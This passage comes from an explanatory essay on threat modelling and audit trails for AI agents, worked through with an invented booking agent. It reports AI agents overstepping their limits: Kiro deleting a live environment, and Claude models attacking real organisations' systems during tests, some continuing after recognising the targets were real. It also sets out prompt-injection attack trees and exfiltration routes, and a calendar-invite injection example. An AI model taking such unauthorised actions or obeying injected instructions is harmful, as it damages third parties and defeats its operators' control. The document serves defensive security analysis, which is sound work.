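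For a cancellation, the program might extract the booking number from the email, check that the booking belongs to the sender, cancel it and send a confirmation. An instruction in the email to fetch other customers' records may fool the model that reads it, but the program has no step that fetches them. The attacker could still trick that model into returning somebody else's booking number, so ordinary software has to check who owns the booking.

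This makes the agent less flexible. If a customer asks for something the plan doesn't cover, the agent has to stop or consult the developer. Peters-Gill and colleagues have since produced Multi-CaMeL, a version for agents that pass work to one another. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded on one benchmark. On another, average task success was 3.2 percentage points lower than with safeguards applied to individual agents. Both systems in that comparison had protection, so the drop relative to an unprotected system could be larger.

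A score of zero is more believable here than for a detector because it depends on what the software permits rather than on the model's ability to resist persuasion. It still depends on how well someone wrote the security rules.

### Accidents

Meta acknowledges that the rule of two does not protect against an agent's own mistakes, such as the accidental cancellation of paid bookings.

A larger accident may have happened at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. In mid-December 2025, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to a system that customers used. Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the environment, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Kiro had the same permissions as its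 operator, and no second person had to approve the change, although AWS normally requires this.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and not AI. It said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. It also said that the interruption affected one service, a tool that helps customers track their AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers contacted it about the problem. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) calls the event a "regional outage", which is a broader description than Amazon's account supports. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving an AI tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", though The Decoder cites it as denying only that the second incident affected a customer-facing AWS service.

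Amazon's account of the December outage explains why Kiro was able to delete the environment, while the Financial Times' concerns why it did so, which makes the two easier to reconcile than the dispute suggests. The distinction matters for a threat model because the two problems need different fixes. Narrower permissions and a second reviewer, which Amazon has since made mandatory for access to live systems, would stop a tired engineer as well as an AI agent from making such a deletion. But if an agent tends to solve problems by deleting things, it will do so again wherever its permissions allow.

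The booking developer could have the tool software count how many rows a command would change and ask for confirmation if there are more than, say, ten. The developer should also keep backups that the agent cannot reach.

### When an agent exceeds its scope and nobody is attacking

An agent that breaks into a stranger's systems while trying to complete its assigned task is harder to classify. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three such cases. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

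In these tests, a model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, the models had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. The prompt also set no limits on where to look.

The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real but continued the attack. Mythos 5 raised the possibility early on, then rejected it after further reasoning. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

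Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) argue in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* that organisations cannot tell when an agent has deviated, or who is at fault, unless they have set explicit limits on what it may do. By that standard, the prompt left the scope of the task unclear. But neither Anthropic nor Irregular had the right to permit an attack on someone else's computers, so the access was unauthorised regardless of how the prompt was worded.

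A team could classify the agent as an insider, since it already has credentials and a place inside the system. The team could then apply the controls that companies use for staff, such as separate accounts, minimal permissions, a second approval for dangerous steps and monitoring for unusual activity. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential does not establish which actions an agent is authorised to take. The comparison with staff is weaker on intent. Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own. Companies also rely on employees' fear of dismissal or prosecution, but an agent has no job to lose.

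Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, which in effect classifies them as a fault. The controls for such a fault are to check every route to the internet before a test, block outgoing connections by default and watch the logs during the test. Reliably blocking outgoing connections would have prevented all three incidents.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident that partly supports this view. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own task impossible and tried eight times to exit, but had no way to do so. It then attacked a real machine.

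However, the open connection explains only how the models could reach strangers' systems. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 tried and failed to get malicious code into a real software project. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed the run from a particular point. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models under similar conditions. It is hard to attribute that gap to the environment. The institute also found that Mythos 5 often acknowledged the risk of harm and continued anyway.

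Such behaviour seems to be rare overall. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases as serious as the four already known. But the replays are better evidence of what a model will do when it has the opportunity.

A team can account for these differences between models by treating the agent as a threat source. It describes the agent's capability and access, as it would an attacker's, but instead of intent, it records what the agent tends to do when something blocks its task or its instructions are ambiguous. It then writes down the agent's scope and when the agent must stop, and tests the agent on impossible tasks in a sealed environment. The team repeats these tests whenever the model changes, which it would have no reason to do if it saw only a network fault.

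Unlike an ordinary fault, an agent can also look for a way around a safeguard. If a read-only account blocked a cancellation, the booking agent might search the workspace, find the main database password and use that instead. When an agent is searching for gaps in two independent safeguards, engineers cannot safely rely on the common assumption that both are unlikely to fail together.

A separate category could let a company blame the agent for a connection that its own staff left open. It still seems the best of the three for a threat model, provided that the team keeps the controls for insiders and faults. Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck, in SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*, warns that "a model's own judgement is not a containment control". Business Today's *Anthropic resumes Claude testing after real world hacks* lists Anthropic's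 later changes: a classifier that can block attempts to escape a test environment, stronger isolation for high-risk tests, and a requirement that outside evaluators stress-test their sandboxes and monitor the models continuously.

### Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act

Article 15(5) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk AI systems to withstand "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting weaknesses in the system. The protections must include, where appropriate, measures against data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components used in training), adversarial examples or model evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

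Gardhouse and Oueslati object that this list reflects familiar threats and omits ones specific to agents, such as prompt injection. The term does not appear, but the wording can reasonably be read to cover it. The general duty that precedes the list is broad. A customer may be entitled to email the booking agent but is not authorised to redirect it, and a hidden instruction is an attempt to alter what the system does. The word "include" also suggests that the list is not exhaustive.

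The Act describes adversarial examples as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which could also apply to an injected email. A model that follows an instruction in the email makes a mistake about who was entitled to give that instruction, even if its developers trained it to follow instructions.

The omission matters more in practice, because a company could test for the named attacks but not for prompt injection. Gardhouse and Oueslati want the EU's harmonised standards, technical documents companies can follow to show compliance, to address agents explicitly. The duty also applies only to high-risk systems. The booking agent probably isn't one, but an agent that helps a public authority decide who gets housing assistance probably is.

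Article 15(5) fits the Anthropic incidents poorly because no third party was trying to alter the models' behaviour. Article 15(4) fits better. It requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when a system interacts with people or other systems. This comparison leaves aside whether the Act would apply to such tests.

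## Scoring the risks: a worked example and its limits

The booking developer cannot fix every problem at once and needs a way to decide which to fix first. *MATRA*, Van hamme and colleagues' method, scores each harmful outcome from 1 to 9. It starts with the damage and works backwards to the ways an attacker or an accident could cause it.

### Impact ratings and attack trees

The developer first rates how badly the business would suffer if each of the seven assets lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability. A Low rating means limited disruption and a quick recovery. Moderate means noticeable losses and a recovery that takes extra effort and resources. High means major disruption or heavy losses, with a slow recovery or none. The developer rates attacks and accidents separately, except for availability, where the damage doesn't depend on the cause.

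In the case study, these ratings produce nine "impact scenarios", such as the theft of customer records. Eight rate High, and one, false notes in the agent's long-term memory, rates Moderate. With so little variation in impact, the ranking depends almost entirely on likelihood.

To estimate likelihood, the developer draws an attack tree, a diagram that breaks a harmful outcome into the objectives, techniques and concrete routes that lead to it. The security writer Bruce Schneier described such trees in 1999. The main branches for the theft of customer records look like this:

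- **Outcome:** customer records leave the company
  - **Objective:** take control of what the model does
    - Technique: indirect prompt injection
      - Route: hidden instructions in an attachment to a support email
  - **Objective:** get the records out
    - Technique: make the agent send them with a tool
      - Route: a shell command that uploads them to a website
      - Route: an email
    - Technique: put them inside a web address in the agent's Telegram message
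      - Route: the address of an image, which Telegram fetches automatically
      - Route: a link, which the developer has to click

The attacker has to achieve both objectives but needs only one route to each.

### From routes to a score

Each route gets two ratings. Capability fit compares the attacker's ability with the skill the route demands. It is High if the attacker has enough skill, Moderate if they fall one level short and Low if they fall two levels short. Residual success likelihood is the chance that the route works despite the controls already in place, and it is High if no control applies. A table turns the two ratings into one:

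| Capability fit | Low residual likelihood | Moderate residual likelihood | High residual likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

An attacker will choose the easiest route to each objective, so the objective takes the highest likelihood among its routes. The whole attack fails if any objective fails, so the scenario takes the lowest likelihood among its objectives:

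likelihood of scenario = min over objectives (max over routes to that objective)

Finally, Low, Moderate and High count as 1, 2 and 3, and the risk score is likelihood multiplied by impact.

### The theft of customer data

Van hamme and colleagues rate the malicious customer's capability as Low, but hiding instructions in an attachment takes little skill, so the fit is High. No available control reliably stops prompt injection, so the residual likelihood is also High. The table therefore gives High for the first objective.

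Suppose every route to the second objective takes moderate skill, which makes the fit Moderate. The developer could then add a sandbox that stops shell commands from reaching the network, an allow-list that limits whom the agent can email, and software that removes suspicious web addresses from its messages.

| Route for getting the records out | Default | Sandbox only | Sandbox, allow-list and output cleaning |
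|---|---|---|---|
| Shell command | High | Low | Low |
| Email | High | High | Low |
| Image address | High | High | Low |
| Link | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| **Highest of the four** | **High** | **High** | **Low** |
| **Lowest of the two objectives** | **High** | **High** | **Low** |
| **Risk score, with High impact** | **9** | **9** | **3** |

The agent's messaging tool runs outside the sandbox, so the sandbox doesn't change the score. An injected agent can still email the records or put them in an image URL.

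The developer needs all three controls, including the sandbox. If the developer installed the allow-list and the output cleaning but left out the sandbox, the shell command would still work and the score would still be 9. The score falls only when the last of the three is installed, whichever it is, and then it falls by the full six points. A developer who judged each control by its immediate effect on the score might therefore never install the first one.

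The final score of 3 also looks optimistic. The thief is a customer, and the agent's job includes replying to customers. If the allow-list includes customers, the agent can send the stolen records in an ordinary reply, but if customers are left out, the agent can't answer support mail. A better control would check that any booking details in a reply belong to the person receiving it.

Van hamme and colleagues mention in an appendix that the browser runs outside the sandbox and provides another way to get data out. An injected agent could open a web address that contains the records, and neither the allow-list nor message cleaning would prevent that. The score should stay at 9 unless the developer also restricts which sites the browser can visit. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that a tree is only as complete as the knowledge of the person who draws it.

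The result also depends on the skill ratings. If asking the agent to email some records takes only low skill, the customer's fit for that route is High. The table then gives Moderate, even though the allow-list has cut the residual likelihood to Low, and the risk score is 6.

The same difficulty affects another published result, in which a competitor tries to take the booking site down with a resource-intensive query. Van hamme and colleagues report that the score falls from 9 to 3 once the database limits query time, rejects such queries in advance and caps the number of connections. They rate the competitor's capability as Moderate, so the fit is High for any route that needs low or moderate skill. Under their table, the score would then fall only to 6. It would reach 3 only if writing the query, which is one line long in their example, counted as highly skilled work.

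### The accidental corruption of bookings

The accidental cancellation of paid bookings involves no attacker, so an estimate of how often the event occurs by itself replaces capability fit.

For this risk to occur, the model has to write a wrong command and the command has to change the data. Van hamme and colleagues rate the likelihood of the first as Moderate. They rate the second as High because the agent can write to the whole database. The overall likelihood is the lower of the two, Moderate (2), and the impact is High (3), so the score is 2 × 3 = 6. A read-only database role reduces the second likelihood to Low (1), which lowers the score to 1 × 3 = 3.

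The High impact rating is questionable. In the case study's impact table, damage to the database's integrity is rated High when an attacker causes it but only Moderate when it is accidental. *MATRA* gives each scenario the highest rating across all threat sources, so the accident is also rated High. With a Moderate rating, it would score 4 by default and 2 with the read-only role.

The likelihood is open to question too. The main text tells analysts to use the combination table for accidents as well as attacks. In that table, a Moderate chance of a wrong command and a High chance that nothing stops it combine to High. The appendix instead caps the result at the accident's own likelihood, which keeps it at Moderate. The cap makes more sense, because missing safeguards don't make the model err more often. But the choice changes the answer:

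| Scoring choice | Default | Read-only role |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 6 | 3 |
| Accidental impact rating | 4 | 2 |
| Combination table, High impact | 9 | 6 |
| Combination table, accidental impact rating | 6 | 4 |

The default score ranges from 4 to 9, so the developer can learn little from it alone. But the read-only role lowers the score in every row, so the developer can rely on that comparison.

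Van hamme and colleagues also suggest having the database hold each change open until a person confirms it, which would let the agent keep preparing cancellations.

### What multiplying ratings can hide

Low, Moderate and High are ordinal ratings, which have an order but no fixed distance between them. Multiplying them treats High as three times Low, when the real ratio could be ten or ten thousand.

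In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found that typical tables combining frequency and severity in this way can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. They can give the same rating to very different risks, and sometimes rate the smaller risk higher.

Suppose the developer sets the boundary between Low and Moderate at a 10% chance per year for likelihood and at €1,000 for impact, with High impact starting at €50,000. A fault with a 12% chance of costing €1,500 rates Moderate on both scales and scores 4. A breach with a 9% chance of costing €500,000 rates Low for likelihood and High for impact, so it scores 3. Going by these scores, the developer would fix the fault first, even though the expected yearly loss is €180 from the fault and €45,000 from the breach.

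Cox showed that a risk matrix can do worse than random choice when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, that is, when common problems tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Many security risks fit this pattern. He concluded that people should use matrices with caution and explain the judgements built into them.

Taking the highest likelihood across routes also understates the risk when an attacker can try several. If three routes each have a 30% chance of success and succeed or fail independently, an attacker who tries all of them has a 1 − 0.7³ chance, or about 66%, but the rule gives 30%. Taking the lowest likelihood across objectives overstates the risk when the objectives are independent. Two objectives with a 50% chance each succeed together only 25% of the time, but the rule gives 50%. This overstatement matters less for the theft, because an agent that has obeyed the first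 part of a hidden instruction will probably obey the rest.

Van hamme and colleagues anticipate some of this, arguing that coarse scales and a written rating at every point in the tree limit the effect of personal judgement. The written ratings help because anyone can find a doubtful one and recalculate. Coarse scales make it easier for two analysts to agree, but they also worsen Cox's problem of poor resolution.

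Van hamme and colleagues also propose considering the full attack surface, meaning every feasible route, alongside the easiest one. On this view, the sandbox counts as an improvement because it closes one of the four listed ways to get the records out. But they offer no formula for combining the routes and leave that to future work. For the booking developer, the list of open routes is more useful than the score, which is best treated as a rough label.

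### Measuring likelihood with threat snapshots

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) notes that people favour risk matrices when they have little or no data. But the developer can collect data on at least one likelihood in the tree, the chance that the model obeys a hidden instruction once it has read it.

*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) proposes a unit of measurement for this, the threat snapshot. It freezes an agent just before one call to its model and records the agent's situation, the complete text the model is about to receive, the attacker's aim, where the attack text enters, and a function that scores the model's output from 0 to 1. One call is enough because the model keeps nothing between calls, so everything that can influence its reply is in that text. For the booking agent, the attack would go in the email attachment, and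 the score would be 1 if the model called a tool to fetch other customers' records.

Bazinska and colleagues built snapshots of ten invented applications, each with three levels of defence, and turned them into an online game. Players submitted 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded. The team kept the 210 that worked best across seven models and ran them against 34 models, five times each.

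The best 210 attacks had a mean score of 0.56, against 0.18 for the attacks the team released publicly. Some of that gap is inevitable because the team selected the 210 for their high scores, but a real attacker would do the same. A developer who tested only with the public set could conclude that an agent was three times safer than it is.

Models that reasoned before answering were generally harder to attack, except for the very smallest. Size alone made no meaningful difference. More capable models tended to be more secure, but the two most capable ranked only 8th and 14th for security. The models date from 2025, so the general patterns are more useful now than the ranking.

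A snapshot measures only what happens after the hostile text reaches the model. As Bazinska and colleagues point out, it doesn't measure how likely an agent is to retrieve a poisoned document. That likelihood hardly matters for a support email, because the agent reads them all, but it could be the most important factor for a planted web page.

In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) traced attacks through a whole agent, a research assistant that searches documents and the web, summarises what it finds, refines the summary and writes a report. The team came from NVIDIA and the AI security company Lakera, and one of them also worked on the snapshot study. They ran 21 attacks in each of 22 scenarios, repeated each attack five times for a total of 2,310 runs, and scored the text at three stages.

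The mean score for attacks hidden in search results fell from 0.38 at the first summary to 0.17 in the final report. The paper reports that the two later stages reduced the risk by 68% and 65%, but those figures match the final score only if they are the shares of risk that remained (0.38 × 0.68 × 0.65 ≈ 0.17). The mean score for attacks typed in by the user went from 0.42 to 0.44, so the extra stages gave no protection against them. However, many of the user's attacks sought forbidden content, while the hidden ones sought such things as planted links or false figures, so the point of entry wasn't the only difference between the two groups.

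The booking developer shouldn't expect the same weakening. The research assistant rewrites its material several times in a fixed order, whereas the booking agent can read an email, query the database and send out the result in a single turn.

Ghosh and colleagues also told the assistant's final stage not to include links or phrases unrelated to the topic. This roughly halved the mean score in the scenarios they retested, but at least one attack in each still scored the maximum of 1. The mean is the appropriate figure in the threat model for accidents, because nobody chooses when they happen. A customer can send many emails and keep whatever works, so for deliberate attacks the developer should plan for something closer to the maximum and leave the likelihood of injection at High.

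The scores are approximate. Another language model did much of the scoring, and in a sample of 99 final reports its scores exactly matched those of human graders 76.8% of the time. They slightly favoured the agent, averaging 0.27 against the human graders' 0.30.

A fixed set of attacks is good for comparing versions of an agent, because each version faces the same test, but it can't show that the agent is safe. Old attacks may fail only because they don't suit the new application, and Ghosh and colleagues warn that this creates a false impression of robustness. They treat results on a fixed set as an upper limit on the agent's security. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on work at Microsoft, similarly distinguishes red teaming, where people attack a system to find its weaknesses, from running a benchmark.

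The 2,310 runs also left out conversations with several turns, harmful use of tools and accidents. The developer can measure accidents more directly by giving the agent the cancellation request 100 times on a copy of the database and counting the wrong commands. Even with no errors in 100 independent attempts, the true error rate could be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

### How much people miss

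Scores and measurements apply only to threats that somebody has thought of. *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, tested how well people find threats with STRIDE. In the main part of the study, 41 master's students in ten teams looked for threats to an online newspaper system, using a catalogue of standard threats. Two experts then checked each team's list for precision (the share of its threats that were correct) and recall (the share of the applicable threats that it included).

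The teams' results give an average precision of about 81% (the share of reported threats that were correct) and an average recall of about 36% (the share of actual threats that were found). One team found 53 of 55 threats, which raises the average recall; the median team found only about a quarter. Teams spent an average of 25.1 hours on the work, roughly half of it writing up the threats. Excluding the write-up, they found 1.8 correct threats an hour. Teams that spent longer did not find more.

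The participants were students with a few lectures' training, though Scandariato and colleagues say that this was more than most practitioners at Microsoft received. The scoring is a bigger problem for anyone applying the results to AI, because a threat counted as correct only if it matched an entry in the catalogue. A team that noticed something new would have received a lower precision score. The study measures how thoroughly people apply a checklist and can't show whether they would notice a danger like prompt injection without one.

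Starting from the damage, as *MATRA* does, has some support from industry. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared a technique that considers risk first with one that leaves it until the end. The risk-first participants found twice as many high-priority threats and discussed in detail whether the attacks were feasible. The others found more medium and low-priority threats and finished early. The two techniques did not differ in productivity. A case study like this is suggestive at best, but for a developer with little time, finding more high-priority threats is the more useful result.

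The people who build machine-learning systems may also lack the necessary background. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites interviews at 28 organisations in which most machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure their systems. In another set of interviews, with 72 participants, awareness of security and privacy threats was low because teams prioritised making the product work.

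Methods designed for AI also leave gaps. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three of them to a system similar to the booking agent, which a small company uses to read customers' emails and PDF attachments and write market reports. The three methods identified different threats, and all gave limited help with software supply chains and security problems caused by human behaviour. The researchers judged coverage against OWASP's list for language model applications, so a method could score well by naming the right categories without finding the most important flaw in this system. Teams using one of these methods should check separately for hostile plugins and for approvals that people click through without reading.

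### Automated threat modelling

If the work is slow and people miss so much, software might help. *ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that produces a threat model from a diagram of a system. The tool adds a seventh category to STRIDE, for attacks specific to AI agents. Three AI models that can interpret images each list the threats they identify in the diagram, and a fourth reconciles the lists.

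The evidence from Bandara and colleagues doesn't establish their claim that the results are accurate. They trained the image models on about 1,200 software-generated diagrams and answers, and judged the training partly by its loss curves, which show how closely a model's output matches the expected answers. The error stayed higher on diagrams held back from training than on the training set, and they acknowledge signs of overfitting, where a model learns its examples too closely to do as well on new ones.

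The rest of the evaluation consists of examples. Before training, one model found only prompt injection in a sample diagram. Afterwards it also found poisoned context and unsafe tool use, and suggested remedies. The improvement is plausible, but a longer list is not necessarily more accurate. Bandara and colleagues set aside a sixth of their data for testing, yet report neither precision nor recall. They evaluate the fourth model by comparing its answer with the lists it combined, which can't reveal a threat that all three image models missed.

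Scandariato and colleagues' procedure would be a better test. Experts would agree on the threats in real systems that were new to the tool, then count its correct, incorrect and missing answers. Until somebody does that, the booking developer could use such a tool for suggestions, but not as a reason to skip the analysis. The tool works only from the diagram, so it will probably miss a browser that the developer forgot to draw.

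### When to revise a threat model

Ghosh and colleagues warn that updates to an agent's model, tools or code can make a risk assessment obsolete soon after the team completes it. Scheduled reviews aren't enough, because one small change can undo a control that the score depends on. For example, if the developer gets tired of approving cancellations and gives the agent back its permission to write to the database, the corruption risk immediately returns from 3 to 6.

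The developer should reopen the threat model after any of these changes:

- **The model.** A new version of Claude may resist old attacks better but misread database requests more often.
- **Tools, plugins and permissions.** A second messaging app would bring a new way for hostile text to enter and a new way for records to leave.
- **The business.** If the platform starts to store passport numbers, a theft does more damage even though the agent hasn't changed.
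- **Known attacks.** When a new technique appears in a catalogue such as ATLAS, the developer can look for the objectives it serves in each tree and recalculate only those.
- **An incident or a near miss.** If the agent cancels the wrong bookings on a test copy, the developer has better evidence than the original guess of Moderate.

Each rating needs a date, a reason and the versions of the model and tools it applies to. Otherwise the developer won't know which ratings an update has affected. If the system kept a record of the agent's actions, some of the evidence for new ratings will come from that record, such as how often the agent wrote a faulty command or tried to email an unfamiliar address.

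## What an audit trail of AI decisions should record

An audit trail should show what the agent did and under whose authority. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) includes auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. Under its definition, authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during a run and afterwards.

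*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) extends the idea to a model's whole life, including who approved its training data, its release and any exceptions to the usual rules. The booking developer needs both kinds of record. An entry for a cancellation should identify the version of the system prompt in use, and a separate entry should show who last changed that prompt and why.

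### Debugging logs, monitoring, explanations and audits

An audit trail has to cover every consequential action, because nobody knows in advance which one an investigator will ask about. Debugging logs, which programmers keep to find software faults, can miss actions because programmers can switch them off, sample one request in a hundred or overwrite them every night. They may also record plenty about memory use but nothing about who asked for an action. Ojewale and colleagues have a similar complaint about the tools that track training experiments, which record settings and results in detail but often omit who approved a change.

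Live monitoring checks for problems while the agent is running. For example, a monitor could alert the developer when the agent cancels more than 50 bookings in an hour, then discard the data. The alert might limit the damage, which an audit trail can't do, but it would be little help to someone investigating a month later.

Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that an audit trail establishes the order of events without showing that one caused another. The trail can show that the model left a condition out of a database command, but it can't explain why.

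In an external audit, someone from outside the organisation assesses the system against a standard, using the audit trail as part of the evidence. An auditor can still examine a company that has hardly any records, though the findings will probably be weak. Companies can also keep a complete trail that no outsider ever reads.

### Traceability

How much to record depends on what someone will need to check. CEN, a European standards body, is drafting a logging standard, prEN 18229-1, to support the EU's AI Act. The draft, *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines traceability as the ability to trace an AI system and its history. It takes this wording from EN 18286, a quality management standard. *BSI sets AI quality standard for EU high-risk systems* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the British standards body BSI has now published EN 18286.

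A note in the draft gives the Act's record-keeping rule a narrower meaning. The logs must provide "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning" for an authority or the provider to verify that the system operated in conformity with the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

Nobody placed the booking agent on the market, so the nearest equivalent is the set-up that the developer approved. The agent was running in that set-up when it cancelled the paid bookings, and cancelling bookings is part of its job. An audit trail that covered only those two points might therefore show nothing wrong. The definition suits a regulator who wants to know whether a company ran the product it had declared. The developer also needs the trail to record the exact command, to find out why the paid bookings disappeared.

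### The fields and the questions they answer

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources on how to decide whether an agent may take a particular action. Their list of log fields overlaps heavily with those of Bengio and colleagues and Ojewale and colleagues. Together, the lists suggest these fields:

| Field | Question it answers |
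|---|---|
| Time and identifiers | When did this happen, and which other entries belong to the same task? |
| Requester | Which person or agent asked for it? |
| Delegated authority | What could the agent do on that person's behalf, and until when? |
| Versions | Exactly which model, prompt, chat template and settings produced the output? |
| Input and retrieved material | What had the model read? |
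| Tool calls | What did the agent try to do, with which parameters, and what came back? |
| Policy checks | Which rule allowed or blocked the action? |
| Human approval or override | Who approved or changed the action, and what did they see? |
| Outcome | What changed as a result? |
| Errors | What failed, and what did the system do next? |

One customer email can produce entries in the gateway, the tool software and the database, so each entry needs its own identifier and another shared by every entry for the same task. Ojewale and colleagues propose a short common format with a time, an actor, an event type and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, plus a free-form "details" field for everything else. This works for following a model from training to release, but an agent's query, authority and approval would all go into "details". The format allows extra required fields, and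 a team that runs agents should add them for this information.

When agents pass work to each other, it is easy to lose track of who made the request and what authority was delegated. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Tokyo. The agent hands the job to a second agent, which charges $847 to the user's card, within a limit of $1,500. The only information the payment service has is that the second agent's credential is valid. Unless the log records each handover and the limits in force at that moment, nobody can later connect the charge to the user's request.

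Surapani and colleagues call this the attribution gap. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. They overstate this result when they infer that, if the survey is representative, accountability is absent in about three-quarters of deployments. A company that can trace actions in nine of its ten environments also falls outside the 28%.

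The developer should record the exact model version that the API returns, because the provider can later point a name such as "latest" at a different model. Anthropic applies Claude's chat template on its own servers, so a developer using Claude should enter "not visible" for the template rather than leave the entry blank. Someone who runs a downloaded model can record a hash of the template along with hashes of the weights and other files.

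The material the model read is the most important evidence in a prompt injection. It includes notes from the agent's long-term memory, with the date and source of each. The developer should keep the source of every note, however harmless it seems, because a false note can lead to a wrongful refund weeks later. Surapani and colleagues suggest that a team could save space by keeping the full history of high-risk actions and only a summary of low-risk ones. But saving a note looks like a low-risk action, so the summary could leave out the note's source.

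Bengio and colleagues would also record the agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced it. This text can give an investigator useful leads, but it may not be truthful.

The log should include refused actions as well as completed ones. In another example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains an instruction to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The assistant tries to read the salary and then to send an email, and a policy check blocks both attempts. If the log kept only completed actions, it would show only the calendar summary, and the user would never learn that someone had attacked the assistant.

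### A full record of the faulty cancellation

The developer asked the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days, and the agent cancelled the paid ones too. A full record might look like this, with invented times, versions and numbers:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and identifiers | 3 March 2026, 09:14:22 UTC; event 8841; task 2207 |
| Requester | The developer, from their own Telegram account |
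| Instruction | "Cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days" |
| Delegated authority | Standing permission to manage bookings, from 12 January; write access to the whole database; no expiry date |
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6, as reported by the API |
| Prompt, template and settings | System prompt version 14; chat template not visible; default settings |
| Input and retrieved material | The instruction and the layout of the bookings table; no emails, web pages or memory notes |
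| Tool call | `UPDATE bookings SET status = 'cancelled' WHERE created_at < now() - interval '90 days';` |
| Tool result | Command accepted; 412 rows changed |
| Policy checks | Write permission: allowed; limit on number of rows: none set |
| Human approval | Not requested; current settings do not require it |
| Outcome | 412 bookings cancelled; 412 customer notices sent |
| Errors | None |

Later that morning, the developer discovers that 375 of the 412 bookings were paid, and that the payment software has tried to refund them. The developer adds this as a new entry linked to task 2207 and leaves the original entry unchanged, so readers can tell apart what the system recorded at the time and what people learned afterwards.

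Comparing the instruction with the tool call reveals that the command left out the condition about payment. The input field shows that the model had read no emails during the task, so a hostile email is an unlikely cause. The policy field shows that nobody had set a limit on the number of rows, though such a limit might have stopped the command.

Recording "not requested" in the approval field is more useful than leaving it empty. CEN's draft definition of an event includes an expected change that does not happen, so a missing approval can count as an event.

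### What an investigator loses when a field is missing

An audit trail should record the text of each query an AI agent runs. Suppose a developer asks an agent to change unpaid bookings, and 412 rows change. Without the query, an investigator can't tell whether the model left out the payment condition or wrote a correct query for a database in which the payment software had wrongly marked 375 bookings as unpaid. The developer needs to restrict the agent in the first case and repair the payment software in the second. PostgreSQL can log every command, but by default it doesn't log successful ones. Asking the model to write the query again won't show which happened, because it may write a different one.

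If the log omits the model version, the investigator can still see what went wrong but can't tell whether an update made the error more likely. The developer could check by testing the old and new models on the same instruction and comparing their error rates, but wouldn't know which model to test or which other commands to recheck. The log also wouldn't meet the part of CEN's definition that covers conformity with the approved version.

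Losing the approval field matters most when the agent is supposed to ask permission. If the developer had turned on confirmation for large changes before the incident, a blank field could mean that the developer approved the command, that the request never arrived, or that the agent found a way around the check. The developer might remember which happened, but people in a larger company could have good reason to give different accounts.

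The log should also keep a copy of the screen or message the approver saw, because a recorded "yes" is incomplete without it. If the message was "Cancel old unpaid bookings?", the developer approved text that described the instruction accurately but not the command. Surapani and colleagues recommend showing the approver the operation, its target and parameters, and the sources that influenced it.

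For this incident, the query text is the worst field to lose because there may be no other copy of it. The model version may still be in the agent's configuration history, and an approval may still be in Telegram.

### How a credit-scoring decision differs

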